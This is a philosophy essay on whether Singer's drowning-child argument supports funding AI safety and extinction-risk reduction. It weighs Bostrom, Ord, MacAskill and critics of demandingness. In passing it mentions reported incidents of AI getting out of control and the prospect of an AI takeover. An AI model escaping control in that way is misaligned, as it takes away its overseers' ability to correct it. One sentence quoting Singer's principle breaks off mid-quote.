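# Does the Drowning-Child Argument Extend from Aid to Preventing Catastrophes?

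## What does the drowning-child argument claim?

The drowning-child argument is about what people owe to strangers whose lives are in danger. The philosopher Peter Singer made it in his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". He argued that someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning in it ought to wade in, even though this means muddy clothes. For the same reason, he concluded, people in rich countries ought to give away a good deal of their money to save people dying of hunger and disease abroad. He considered this a duty, so someone who could give but keeps the money does wrong.

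The essay helped to inspire effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. Two of the essay's readers, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income. The organisation's web page with the essay's full text, *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, reports that 11,189 people have taken the pledge.

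Singer wrote about poverty, but his reasoning may also imply a duty to help prevent future catastrophes, including ones that artificial intelligence might cause. That depends a good deal on whether one relies on the case of the pond or on the general principle Singer drew from it.

### The crisis in East Bengal

Singer's own example was a refugee crisis. In March 1971 the Pakistani army began a violent crackdown in the eastern half of the country, where a party seeking autonomy had just won a national election. UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, reports that some 10 million people fled to India between April and December, and that about 6.8 million were living in camps at the start of December. Cholera spread through the camps, and the estimated number of cases rose from 9,500 at the beginning of June to more than 46,000 by the end of September. India's food stocks kept the disaster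 from becoming far worse.

Singer was writing when the refugees numbered nine million, and he cared less about the causes than about the response. Keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and all donors together had given about £65 million, or 14 per cent of that. Britain had given £14.75 million, more than most countries, but its share of the unrecoverable costs of developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner, already exceeded £275 million. Private citizens had mostly done nothing. They had not given large sums or written to their members of parliament to demand more government aid.

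### The premises

In notes for a philosophy class at Pomona College, a lecturer reduces the argument to four lines, which run roughly as follows:

1. Suffering and death are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. By giving aid, we could prevent suffering and death at no such sacrifice.
4. Therefore we ought to give aid.

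Singer does not argue for the first premise, and tells readers who reject it to stop reading. The third premise is a factual claim. Philosophically, the argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, which Singer states in two versions.

Singer's strong principle is that if it is "in our power to prevent something bad from happening ...". A sacrifice is comparable if it means causing something about as bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to bring about a good as significant as the harm. Singer accepts that on this principle people should keep giving until giving more would cause them or their dependents as much suffering as it relieved, which would leave them not much better off than a Bengali refugee.

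The moderate principle differs from the strong one in two ways. It applies only to preventing something "very bad", and it doesn't require anyone to sacrifice "anything morally significant". Singer thought the strong version was correct, but he offered the moderate one to show that even a principle hardly anyone could deny would change ordinary life a great deal. People who buy new clothes to look well dressed, not to keep warm, would give up nothing significant by wearing their old ones and sending the money to famine relief, so under this principle they ought to send it. Most people think of such a gift as charity, which is good to give but not wrong to withhold. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory. Singer concludes that most people draw the line between charity and duty in the wrong place.

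Neither version fits the pond example exactly. The Pomona College lecturer points out that the strong principle requires more than the example can support, because the rescuer risks only some clothes, and a reader who agrees that one must ruin clothes to save a child has not agreed to much larger losses. The moderate principle requires too little. Breaking a promise to meet someone for lunch is morally significant, so the principle would absurdly excuse a passer-by with a lunch appointment from saving the child. Singer later conceded part of this in a postscript answering the philosopher John Arthur. He grants that a person could count being fashionably dressed as morally significant without being obviously irrational, and he says the moderate principle lets people off too easily, but he keeps the strong one.

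Nearly everyone does accept a third, more modest claim, the duty of easy rescue, which requires saving someone in serious danger when doing so takes little sacrifice. The pond case falls under this duty, and the dispute is over how many other cases do.

### Distance and other helpers

Singer expected readers to look for a difference between the pond and Bengal, and he considered two. The first is distance. He writes that it makes no moral difference whether the person he can help is a neighbour's child ten yards away or a Bengali ten thousand miles away whose name he will never learn. Any principle of impartiality rules out discounting people because they are far away. He does allow that we may be better placed to judge what a nearby person needs and to provide it, but in 1971 he thought that fast transport and expert relief workers had largely removed that advantage. In *Outsiders*, Singer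 (2004) maintains that distance itself is irrelevant, but that it can affect how certain we are that help reaches the right person and does some good, and that this certainty can change what we ought to do. This is a larger concession than it looks, because it makes the probability of success relevant again.

The second candidate is the presence of other people who could help. Millions were as able to give to Bengal as Singer was, whereas the passer-by at the pond may be alone. Singer grants that this makes a psychological difference, because people feel less guilty about doing nothing when others are doing nothing too. He denies that it reduces the obligation, and asks whether a passer-by would be less obliged to save the child if several other onlookers were ignoring the child. He also rejects the suggestion that each person need give only £5 because that would have been enough if everyone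 had given it.

### Two ways from the pond to a catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that no later generation could overthrow. An AI safety contribution is money or work that someone gives to reduce the chance that AI systems cause a catastrophe. Both a donation to a research group and a career spent testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour would count.

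Anyone who accepts the strong principle can apply it directly to preventing catastrophes. It covers anything bad that we can prevent and isn't limited to poverty, the present day or identifiable victims. If one child's death is bad, so are the deaths of everyone alive, and losing a month's salary is not comparably bad. The moderate principle gives the same result for any money we would otherwise spend on trifles. The only remaining question is the factual one of whether a contribution does any good and at what price.

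Singer used the principle in this open-ended way. Some critics said that famine relief only postpones starvation until the population has grown again. Singer answered that if they were right, they had the same duty as everyone else but should spend the money on slowing population growth to prevent the later famines. He also thought agricultural development was usually a better investment than food. Such spending would save some people who were not yet hungry, or not yet born, when he wrote.

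This route has two weak points. One is the phrase "in our power to prevent". The passer-by can prevent the drowning, but an ordinary donor can at most make an AI catastrophe slightly less likely. Either the principle doesn't apply to her, or it also covers small reductions in risk, in which case someone has to say how much a small reduction counts. Singer's remark about certainty in 2004 suggests that he would say the principle covers small reductions.

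The other weak point is the support for the principle itself. On the Pomona College lecturer's reconstruction, we start from the conviction that one must save the child, and we believe the principle because it best explains that conviction. But a student in the class proposed a rival principle, differing from Singer's by one word, that we must prevent *nearby* bad things. It explains the pond case equally well and has no implications for famine. The lecturer did not believe that nearness matters but admitted to having no proof. The passer-by would also still have to save the child if the duty were limited to people already in danger, or to attempts that will probably succeed. The pond case alone cannot establish which of these principles is true, and they have different implications for catastrophes.

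The second way to extend the argument relies on the example instead of a principle. More people accept the verdict about the pond than accept any theory of why it holds, so Thomas Sinclair observes in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others* that a defender of effective altruism might "appeal to the example but skip the principles". The method is to change one feature of the case at a time and ask whether the verdict changes. If a gift to charity resembles the pond in every respect that matters, then it is wrong not to give. A person can follow this reasoning without accepting utilitarianism or any other particular moral theory. But it establishes a duty only where the resemblance holds, so each new cause has to be compared with the pond. Three features of the original case matter most for this comparison.

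The rescuer loses very little. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle* (1997), Singer compared the cost of saving a life abroad to that of a new CD, a shirt or a night out, and argued that giving would remain a cheap way to save lives even if aid organisations wasted a substantial part of the money. These prices were optimistic, and saving a life today costs closer to a few thousand dollars, even through the most effective charities. A donation to AI safety can be as small as any other, though changing careers is a larger sacrifice. Unlike the need in the pond case, the need for donations never ends, and the philosopher Travis Timmerman has objected that a long series of inexpensive rescues adds up to a large expense.

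The passer-by will almost certainly save the drowning child, but other acts may fail. A common measure for such acts is expected lives saved, which is the number of lives an act might save multiplied by the probability that it saves them. Suppose a gift has one chance in 100,000 of averting a disaster that would kill a million people. Its expected lives saved are ten, compared with one for a gift that is certain to save one child. The first gift is ten times better by this measure, but it has a 99,999 in 100,000 chance of saving nobody. Its probability of success is therefore much less like the passer-by's than that of the gift that is certain to save a child.

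The drowning child is one particular child, a few steps away and in plain view. The people a catastrophe would kill are scattered across the world and possibly across centuries, and nobody can say which of them a given contribution would save.

### Requiring and permitting reasons

The philosopher Theron Pummer gives the most careful recent version of the argument by analogy, and some of his vocabulary is useful for weighing these differences. Daniel Muñoz's review of Pummer's 2023 book, *The Rules of Rescue*, begins with two of its cases. In Costless Rescue, you can save a stranger's life without any sacrifice. In Costly Rescue, you can save the stranger only by suffering something very painful and disruptive, though short of death, such as the loss of your legs. Nearly everyone agrees that you must help in the first case and need not in the second.

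The stranger's life is worth the same in both cases. Pummer explains the difference with two kinds of reason. A requiring reason tends to make an act obligatory, and the threat to the stranger provides one in each case. A permitting reason can stop an act from being obligatory. The loss of your legs is a permitting reason strong enough to cancel the requirement, but it does not count against the rescue in any other way. Giving up your legs for a stranger is still the better thing to do, and admirable. If you could save the stranger only by crushing an unwilling bystander's legs, the reason against acting would itself be a requiring reason, and it would make the rescue wrong. Muñoz thinks this analysis is essentially right, but complains that Pummer never explains why a loss to oneself should remove the obligation and leave the rescue's merit otherwise unchanged.

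Besides costs, Pummer's permitting reasons include autonomy (the freedom to decide how one's own life goes) and special connections to particular people and causes. Someone may choose to become a doctor in poor countries even if they could save more lives, and live more comfortably, as a banker who gives to charity.

In these terms, the pond case involves a strong requiring reason to save the child and almost no permitting reason not to. Singer's critics can argue that in any other case the requiring reason is weaker or the permitting reasons are stronger. According to Sinclair, Pummer discounts the strength of a requiring reason by the probability that the attempt will fail. That discount is severe for a contribution to AI safety, but Pummer also holds that the requiring reasons to save different people add up, so the number of people at risk strengthens the overall requiring reason.

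Sinclair doubts that such adjustments capture everything. He suspects that the particular wrong of walking away from the pond lies in taking in the child's plight and carrying on regardless. Most people who fail to donate have never engaged with anyone's plight to that degree. In one of his examples, a cyclist rides past a school beside a dangerous river and does not notice that a five-year-old has slipped out through a faulty gate. The cyclist was close by and could have saved the child. Sinclair does not think this failure is comparable to leaving a child in the pond, even if the cyclist had spent years warning the authorities about the gate.

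The gate also illustrates the difference between rescue and prevention. A cyclist who notices the child and pulls her back from the water rescues someone already in danger. A neighbour could have paid to mend the gate a year earlier, but no child was in danger then, and perhaps none would ever have got out. If the neighbour pays and nothing happens, nobody will know whether the money saved a life. Most AI safety contributions are like mending the gate, and so are some kinds of aid, such as vaccinating healthy children. Singer's principle treats the cyclist and the neighbour alike, since both can prevent something bad. Someone who argues only from the pond case has to show that the neighbour's case is similar enough to the cyclist's.

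## Did Singer and the early effective altruists apply the argument to human extinction?

Singer and two co-authors argued in a 2013 essay that people should help prevent human extinction, but they didn't use the drowning-child example. Their argument relied on the probability and size of a disaster and, above all, on the generations who would never be born. Effective altruists had already encountered that last consideration in work that didn't draw on Singer's example.

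### From one child to the best charity

Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can in 2009 to raise money for the very poor. Its original pledge committed members to help people in developing countries, but the organisation later widened it to any cause. Singer's argument contributed directly to the founding. In *The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism*, a 2022 profile, MacAskill credits his conversion to an undergraduate seminar at Cambridge, where he came across "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" at eighteen. In a 2026 podcast conversation with Singer, which Singer excerpted in *New podcast release Will MacAskill*, he said he had accepted the duty to give as a teenager but had lacked the motivation to act on it. Meeting people who lived on £9,000 a year and had pledged to give away the rest had a big effect on him. He now lives on the equivalent of £20,000 a year and donates everything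 above that.

Effective altruists did add a concern with finding the most effective way to help, though. The passer-by has one child to save and one way to save her, whereas a donor has thousands of charities to choose from. Singer told Ayesha Kabir, in *'Effective altruism' is about finding the most effective ways to help others*, that the movement combines altruism with the ordinary wish to get good value from limited resources, as when buying a phone. In his conversation with Singer, MacAskill gave the example that $5,000 can either save a child's life or give someone in a rich country perhaps one extra month of life. The drowning-child argument supports giving, but it doesn't address how to choose among charities. Singer more or less accepts this. He told Big Think, in *Alive and well*, that he doesn't think anyone could read his article as specifically advocating effective altruism.

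People who promise to support whatever does the most good will support poverty relief only until someone persuades them that another cause does more. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, MacAskill calls the movement's basic ideas uncontroversial and says the real uncertainty is about which causes, charities and careers follow from them.

### The people who would never exist

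The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) made a rival argument in *Astronomical Waste*. He tried to estimate how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it has about ten trillion stars and that each could support ten billion people. On those assumptions, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed. If one also counts minds running on computers, the figure rises to about 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second.

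Bostrom argued that utilitarians should follow the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" rather than try to advance technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, but nothing people do now is likely to bring their settlement forward by more than some decades, so he thought it mattered much more whether humanity settles them at all. He estimated that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

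Bostrom's argument is very different from Singer's. The child in the pond exists and is about to die, whereas nearly all the people in Bostrom's total don't exist and never will if a catastrophe happens, so it is hard to say who has suffered the loss. Singer stressed in 1972 that his principle required people only to prevent what is bad, not to promote what is good. One can reply that a universe without happy people is itself bad, but that reply depends on a theory of value that people don't accept merely by agreeing to ruin their clothes to save a child.

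Bostrom also considered readers who reject it and hold a person-affecting view. On this view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist already or who will exist anyway, and extinction is bad because of what it does to them. He estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. This would be an enormous disaster, but he put it "in the same big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease. A person with this view should treat existential risk as very important, but not more important than everything else, and should work wherever they are most useful. Of Bostrom's arguments, this one is closest to the drowning-child argument because all the victims are real people, but it gives no general priority to preventing extinction.

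Bostrom added that some people alive today might live long enough, thanks to new medical technology, to benefit from settling space. He thought it unwise to put the chance below one per cent, and the benefits could be vast. If he is right, people who care only about those already alive have a strong reason to prevent extinction. But they also have a reason to want technology to advance quickly, before those people die of old age, and this can weigh against caution.

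### Singer's case for preventing extinction

Ten years later, Beckstead, Singer and Wage (2013) made a similar case to a general audience in *Preventing Human Extinction*. They began by arguing that no sane person would ignore a possible nuclear meltdown just because its probability was only one in a thousand. When we can reduce the risk of a truly catastrophic outcome "at an acceptable cost, we should do so", they wrote.

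That sentence closely resembles Singer's moderate principle. The important difference is that it concerns reducing the risk of a harm rather than preventing one, which deals with the worry that no single donor can prevent a catastrophe. The authors also weight the badness of an outcome by its probability, as a count of expected lives saved does, and this determines how much a small reduction in risk counts. They offer no argument that failing to reduce a risk is wrong in the way that leaving a child to drown is wrong. The reactor example is meant to make this obvious, and it may do so for the people who run the reactor. It is less clear that a stranger who could pay for better safety valves has the same duty.

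They were also cautious about what anyone could achieve. Governments had tracked most of the large asteroids, scaled back their nuclear arsenals and set up systems to detect new diseases. The authors thought all of these efforts could probably be improved, but they knew of no systematic comparison of the available strategies, so they suggested more research as a first step. They didn't mention AI by name, though it would fall under the "dangerous future technologies" on their list.

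Their asteroid example shows why they went on to discuss future generations. They put the chance of an extinction-sized asteroid hitting the Earth this century at about one in a million. With some seven billion people alive in 2013, that comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths over a hundred years, fewer than malaria kills in a typical week. Someone who cared only about existing people would prefer asteroid tracking to mosquito nets only if the tracking were extremely cheap.

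Beckstead and colleagues held that the worst thing about extinction would be the absence of everyone who might have come later, and that the deaths of billions would be "by far, not the worst thing" about it. They asked readers to imagine that the Toba supervolcano had wiped out our ancestors when it erupted about 70,000 years ago. They thought the victims' suffering would have been trivial compared with the loss of the about 100 billion people who have lived since then.

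They anticipated the objection that nobody can benefit from being brought into existence. They replied that a child born to a short life of constant pain is harmed by being born, and if existence can harm someone, it can presumably benefit someone too. Otherwise, they argued, it would always be wrong to have children, since every birth carries some risk of a miserable life and nothing could make up for it. I don't think a defender of the objection has to accept this last step, because parents gain a great deal from having children, and that might justify a small risk.

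 Someone can hold that existence never benefits the child and still think most parents do nothing wrong.

In the same year, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013) defended the thesis in its title, which is bolder than the joint essay's. Singer stayed closer to the joint essay and gave its title to the last chapter of his 2015 book *The Most Good You Can Do*, after chapters on poverty and animal suffering.

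### When the risk is one in ten

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) made AI central to the discussion. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in ten from AI and about one in a million from an asteroid or comet. These were his own judgements, and nobody can measure the AI risk the way astronomers can measure the rate of impacts. But if the AI figure is roughly right, the case for acting no longer depends on people who don't yet exist.

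Ord used both kinds of reason. He wrote about the deaths of everyone alive and what humanity owes to its past, as well as the future it might lose. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen cites Ord and Bostrom for the argument from the number of future lives. He contrasts it with the view that humanity is worth conserving as a valuable thing that already exists, though neither has much to do with rescuing anyone.

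The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives a recent example of the case for preventing extinction that counts only people alive today. His colleague Jacob Tsimerman had won a Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute, although he had always worried more about climate change and didn't know how much he should worry about AI. He reasoned that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure is right only if he means 0.1 percentage points. If the risk is one in ten and mathematicians remove a thousandth of it, the figure falls to about 800,000, which is still a great many people, but it is hard to know whether they can reduce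 the risk by even that much.

*Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, by researchers at the Global Priorities Institute, also denies that concern about AI has to rest on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is among the most important things we can do. It says ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might justify that concern.

### Money and attention

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder associated with effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A total this large shows that AI became a serious cause for the movement's donors, but not that it overtook poverty, because the figure leaves out what the same donors gave to other causes.

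The change in attention is easier to see. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded, decided in 2025 to concentrate on advanced AI. Giving What We Can has shifted less, and recommends funds for global health and animal welfare as well as for reducing catastrophic risks. MacAskill named *The Precipice* first when the podcaster Tim Ferriss asked which books he most often gave as gifts or had learned most from.

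MacAskill's explanation for turning to AI is mostly about timing and includes no new moral argument. In 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill century in a decade navigating intelligence explosion*, he says he has changed his mind about how soon AI might match human abilities, and takes seriously the possibility that it will happen within three to five years. By 2026 he was telling Singer that his greatest worry was an intense concentration of power once AI can do the work of most people. This could be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone, and it resembles the drowning-child case less than extinction does.

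### Singer's second thoughts

Singer grew uneasy as the movement turned its attention to human extinction. His complaint about "rather speculative long-termism" prompted a reply in Oxford Political Review, *Is AI safety rather speculative long termism* (2019), which argued that AI safety deserved donations even at the expense of charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation. Singer's doubt was partly practical. He has said that he could understand spending money on asteroids, because people can look for them and try to deflect them, but that he found it very hard to see what anyone could do about an AI takeover. The passer-by at the pond doesn't face this difficulty, because he can see how to help.

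In 80,000 Hours' *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed*, Singer also suspected that extinction would attract a much narrower group of people than poverty or animal suffering, and he wanted the movement to reach smaller donors with more conventional concerns.

Singer made his fullest criticism two years later in *The Hinge of History* (2021), a response to Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, who had suggested that this century might decide whether life spreads through the galaxy. Singer granted that this could be true, but he was alarmed by how small every other problem looks beside it and how much people might feel entitled to do in its name. He pointed out that Marx never expected a government to terrorise its people on his behalf. Singer didn't accuse anyone in the movement of planning atrocities. The danger he described doesn't arise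 in the drowning-child case, because saving the child could hardly justify anything worse than trespassing.

Singer recommended reducing extinction risk by means that also help people now. If we are living at a decisive moment, he wrote, lifting people out of poverty and educating them is as likely to help "as almost anything else we might do", and if we are not, it will have done good anyway. The 2013 essay had raised this possibility and left it open. Singer now endorsed it, but offered little evidence. The person who reposted his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it extremely unlikely that poverty relief reduces existential risk as well as targeted work such as AI safety research. A commentary from the Prindle Institute (2022) defended Singer's view on the ground that better values and more just societies would leave future people better able to respond to a crisis. That is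 plausible for slow-moving dangers, but if MacAskill is right that AI could match human abilities within a few years, children who start school today will not finish in time to help.

None of this amounts to a rejection of the 2013 argument. When Singer answered questions on the same forum in July 2024, he said the movement's biggest mistake was putting too much emphasis on longtermism. But he also said he was "not against longtermism at all" and compared the neglect of future beings to the neglect of distant people. One participant asked whether there was a principled place to stop once one accepts expected-value reasoning, which assigns astronomical value to reducing extinction risk. Singer replied that he had no good answer, and that his own was "more pragmatic than principled".

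Singer's later remarks follow the same line. In the Associated Press interview *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement* (2026), he said that concern about AI safety was understandable given the incidents in which AI had got out of control, and that things could get much worse. But he called it a complete mischaracterisation to say that effective altruism is all about AI. He hoped the fortunes that people at AI companies have promised to give away would go towards helping the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty and ending factory farming. He also co-wrote an article for *Nautilus* warning that AI systems that readily supply meat recipes could increase the consumption of factory-farmed animals. The article is quoted in a hostile commentary in Science and Culture Today, *"Moral Philosopher" Decries AI "Speciesism"* (2026).

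### The same principle or a new one?

On one reading, effective altruists came to focus on extinction risk by applying Singer's principle to the facts. In 1972 he had already told donors to ignore distance and to look beyond food aid. A donor who moves her money from mosquito nets to AI safety may have kept the same moral views and changed her mind only about how likely a catastrophe is and what her money can do about it. Singer's comparison between future people and distant people supports this reading, although he would prefer that she keep funding nets.

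Critics see longtermism as a departure from Singer's argument. Ben Chugg, in *What we don't owe the future*, praises Singer for starting a moral revolution on behalf of the global poor, but considers longtermism a fantasy that offers nothing concrete. The criticism has some merit. A child with malaria is as real as the child in the pond, and a donor has good evidence that a net will protect her, whereas Bostrom's trillions are only potential people. Giving their absence overriding importance requires accepting claims about the value of creating people that Singer's example was not designed to support.

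The second reading is right about the argument from future generations, which was already in print when the movement began and was adopted by Singer in 2013. The first is right about the argument from people now alive, at least as an application of the principle. Gowers's eight million are all living people whose deaths would be bad, and most donors could help without sacrificing anything comparable. But that argument works only if the estimated risk is high and a contribution measurably lowers it. For a risk as small as the asteroid's, the expected deaths number a few thousand, and the donor has to count future generations again or go back to buying bed nets.

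## Do many small rescues still count as easy?

A donor with a duty to make one small sacrifice at a time may end up having to give away nearly everything she owns, because her money could always save another child. Whether she must do so depends on how much she can be required to give for a single rescue, and on whether the cost of earlier rescues counts when deciding if she must make the next one.

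### The price of one rescue

The passer-by loses so little that almost any principle about helping explains why he must save the child. In *How Much for the Child?*, Barry and Øverland (2011) ask how much more he would be obliged to give up. They assume that nobody else can save her, that he did nothing to put her in danger and that he has no special tie to her.

Singer's strong principle would require a rescuer to give up almost anything short of his life. The moderate principle is harder to apply, because Singer never explains what makes a loss morally significant. Selling one's flat to pay for a sick child's treatment is clearly a significant loss, but it isn't obvious what "morally" adds. If it means that the seller must go without something she really needs, selling the flat usually wouldn't count, because most owners could move somewhere much smaller and still have shelter. The moderate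 principle therefore requires either far less than the strong one or nearly as much, depending on how one reads "morally".

Singer's 2009 book *The Life You Can Save* gives a third version of his principle, which says people must prevent something bad unless they would sacrifice something "nearly as important". Barry and Øverland test whether a hand is nearly as important as a life by imagining an outsider who can prevent only one of two losses. She ought to save one person's life rather than another person's hand, even if several more people would each lose a hand. A hand is therefore not nearly as important as a life, so on this version you would have to give up your own hand to save a stranger's life.

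Few people accept that. In one of Barry and Øverland's cases, a traveller comes to a hospital in a deserted area, where a surgeon could save a dying child within the hour, but only with a serum made from a human limb. They think the traveller may refuse to give one up. Anyone should accept a haircut or a kick in the leg to save a child's life, and they think a person should probably accept the loss of a finger too, unless she is a pianist or needs all ten for some other reason. Their rule is that one must prevent something very bad if doing so requires only a moderate sacrifice, relative to what the victim stands to lose. Not everyone sets the limit there. Richard Arneson begins his chapter *Moral limits on the demands of beneficence?* (2004) from the conviction that one ought to save the child "even at considerable cost and risk".

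Cases about money seem to support Arneson. In one by the philosopher Peter Unger, Bob has put most of his retirement savings into a Bugatti, and a runaway trolley is heading for a child. Bob can throw a switch that sends the trolley into his car instead. Singer reports that people almost always think Bob acts badly if he saves the car. Barry and Øverland agree, but they compare him with a second Bob, who is banking online when he overhears his neighbours through an open door. Their son will die without a helicopter flight and an operation that they can't afford. The second Bob could pay for both with a click, but it would take most of his savings. Barry and Øverland think it is permissible for him to decline, even though the child would then die and paying would cost him about as much as the first Bob would lose.

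They explain the difference partly by the first Bob's recklessness in keeping his savings in a car and parking it on a railway siding. Few readers who condemn him are probably thinking about how he kept his savings, so their other explanation is better. They think it matters whether anyone will share the cost. Suppose Bob can save a child from an avalanche only by diverting it onto the new house that holds most of his savings. We can insist that he divert it if we would help him rebuild, but we shouldn't judge him harshly for refusing if we would leave him to bear the loss alone. Anyone who wants to blame him has to be willing to split the cost equally with him, even if 99 other people could help to pay and won't.

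Barry and Øverland also give a practical reason for keeping the limit moderate. If people had to make enormous sacrifices for anyone they found in danger, they would learn to stay away from accidents, and more victims would die.

Even so, Barry and Øverland accept that their rule probably demands much more than the affluent now give. The few thousand dollars it takes to save a life through an effective charity are a moderate loss for many people in rich countries. The rule also leaves open what someone must do after saving the first child. If losing a finger to save a child counts as a moderate loss, someone who comes upon ten children one after another and loses a finger saving each will have no fingers left.

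### Lisa's walk to the bank

Readers of the pond story assume that the passer-by has rarely had to save a drowning child before and rarely will again. Timmerman, in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, argues that the story's force depends largely on this unstated assumption. A donor is in a very different position, as Singer himself makes clear in *The Life You Can Save*. He writes that someone who has just saved a child by giving $200 shouldn't celebrate with champagne or even a film, because the money spent on celebrating could go towards saving another child.

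Timmerman's own story makes the repetition explicit. Lisa's bank tells her that hackers are taking $200 from her account every five minutes and will continue until she comes in to stop them. The bank won't refund her. It is just across the street, but on the way she finds hundreds of shallow ponds with a small child drowning in each. Pulling out a child takes about five minutes, so every rescue costs her $200, and once she enters the bank, all the remaining children will drown. The hackers return and the ponds fill with children again every day for the rest of her life.

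An hour of rescuing saves twelve children and costs Lisa $2,400. On the 2009 version of Singer's principle, she must continue until saving another child would mean sacrificing something nearly as important as the child's life. She could perhaps keep enough for a studio flat and a healthy diet, but she would lose her house, car, books and art. She could never replace them, because whatever she earned the next day would go towards saving more children. Timmerman thinks it must be permissible for her, at least once in eighty years, to reach the bank early enough to afford an evening at the theatre. If so, the principle is false, because it has no exceptions.

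He concedes to Singer that we have duties to people we haven't harmed, that distance makes no moral difference, and that Lisa would owe just as much if other people were standing around. He doesn't say how many children she must save, though he suspects it is a great many. He wants to show that a person can believe the passer-by must save the child without believing Singer's principle, and that the principle is wrong.

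Impartial consequentialists hold that we should always bring about the best outcome, counting everyone equally. Timmerman expects them to insist that Lisa must keep rescuing children, and he doesn't try to convert them. But Singer set out to show that people with ordinary moral beliefs are already committed to his conclusion, and they aren't if they think Lisa may stop to see a play.

One might also doubt that reactions to such a bizarre story are evidence of anything. Singer would probably agree, since he distrusts intuitions about particular cases. Timmerman replies that the judgement about Lisa is no less reliable than the judgement about the pond, so if we reject both, Singer's principle loses its support.

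This reply is hard to resist, but it supports only the more modest of Timmerman's conclusions. A reader who distrusts both judgements has no reason either to accept or to reject the principle. Reactions to Lisa may also depend on whether we picture her whole life or the evening itself. One trip to the theatre seems the least she could have in eighty years, but it is much less clear that she may leave for the theatre while a child drowns beside her.

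The story is less of a problem for Singer's moderate principle. Giving up one evening at the theatre isn't morally significant, at least compared with a child's life, but giving up every such evening for a lifetime probably is. The principle therefore allows Lisa an occasional play if we add up her sacrifices, but no plays at all if we judge each sacrifice separately. Singer's wording doesn't settle which we should do.

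### Adding up the sacrifices

The philosopher Garrett Cullity distinguishes two ways of judging the sacrifice involved in helping. On the iterative approach, Lisa compares the cost of the next rescue with what the child stands to lose, and ignores everything she has already given up. On the aggregative approach, she counts all her sacrifices together and may stop when the total becomes too great. The iterative approach gives almost the same answer every time, since the five-hundredth child needs her as badly as the first and costs the same $200 to save.

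Cullity's book *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004) defends the aggregative approach by arguing that the iterative one undermines our reasons for helping anybody. According to Eden's *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, a bookseller's summary of the book, he holds that duties to help each other make sense only if it isn't wrong to live a life free of extremely demanding restrictions. The argument runs roughly as follows:

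1. We ought to help other people to stay alive, and also to have the friendships and pursuits that make their lives fulfilling.
2. We can't have a duty to help people do something that is wrong for them to do.
3. On the iterative approach, it is wrong to spend time and money on friendships and pursuits whenever the same time and money could save a life.
4. So on the iterative approach we have no duty to help people to have these things, which contradicts the first step.

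Suppose a violinist's hand is caught in a door, and a stranger can free it before she loses the use of her fingers. He surely ought to, partly because of what playing means to her. But if she should have sold the violin years ago and spent her evenings raising money for malaria nets, he would be helping her to go on doing wrong. Cullity's argument implies that she was never wrong to spend her evenings playing.

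In his review of Cullity's *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, also published under that title, Brand-Ballard praises Cullity's treatment as meticulous and even-handed, but he and Arneson have both written replies to this argument. The second step is the easiest to dispute. A doctor ought to treat a miser even though doing so returns him to a life in which he wrongly hoards his money. His life can be good for him, and worth saving, even if he ought to lead it differently.

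The argument also has trouble with the people who receive aid. A mother who receives a malaria net has hardly anything to give away, so even the iterative approach allows her to spend an evening with her friends. We can therefore have a duty to help her whether or not the violinist may keep her violin. Cullity stresses that what makes life fulfilling is fundamentally the same for rich and poor. Such an evening may well be worth as much to the violinist as to the mother, but the violinist could have used hers to save someone's life, and the mother probably couldn't.

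Cullity's argument therefore doesn't prove that we should add up our sacrifices, and the case for doing so still rests largely on stories such as Lisa's. The aggregative approach also has an awkward consequence, because if past sacrifices count, someone who has given a fortune to charity might be free to walk past a drowning child.

### A rescue every minute

In *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer describes a case he calls Frequent NearPlus, in which you can save a nearby stranger every minute for $3,000 each. An hour of this would cost $180,000, more than many people have. If you may stop at some point, distance can't be the reason. A donor who stops giving to a distant charity can then defend herself on the same grounds, whatever they are, without claiming that distance matters.

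Pummer rejects the idea that the reason to help weakens with each rescue. The hundredth stranger has as much to lose as the first. If earlier rescues weakened the reason to save her, they would weaken it even when saving her required no sacrifice. A person who had already spent a fortune on rescues could then leave someone to die rather than press a button, and a promise to meet a friend for lunch might even outweigh a stranger's life. Nobody thinks that past generosity makes such choices permissible.

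Pummer holds instead that the requiring reason keeps its full strength while the permitting reason grows, because each new sacrifice adds to everything else the rescuer has sacrificed, or will sacrifice, to help people over her lifetime. Losing $3,000 is a much better excuse for someone who has already given away $300,000 than for someone who has given nothing. If past sacrifices only add weight to the present one, the rescuer still has to press the free button, because pressing it requires no sacrifice.

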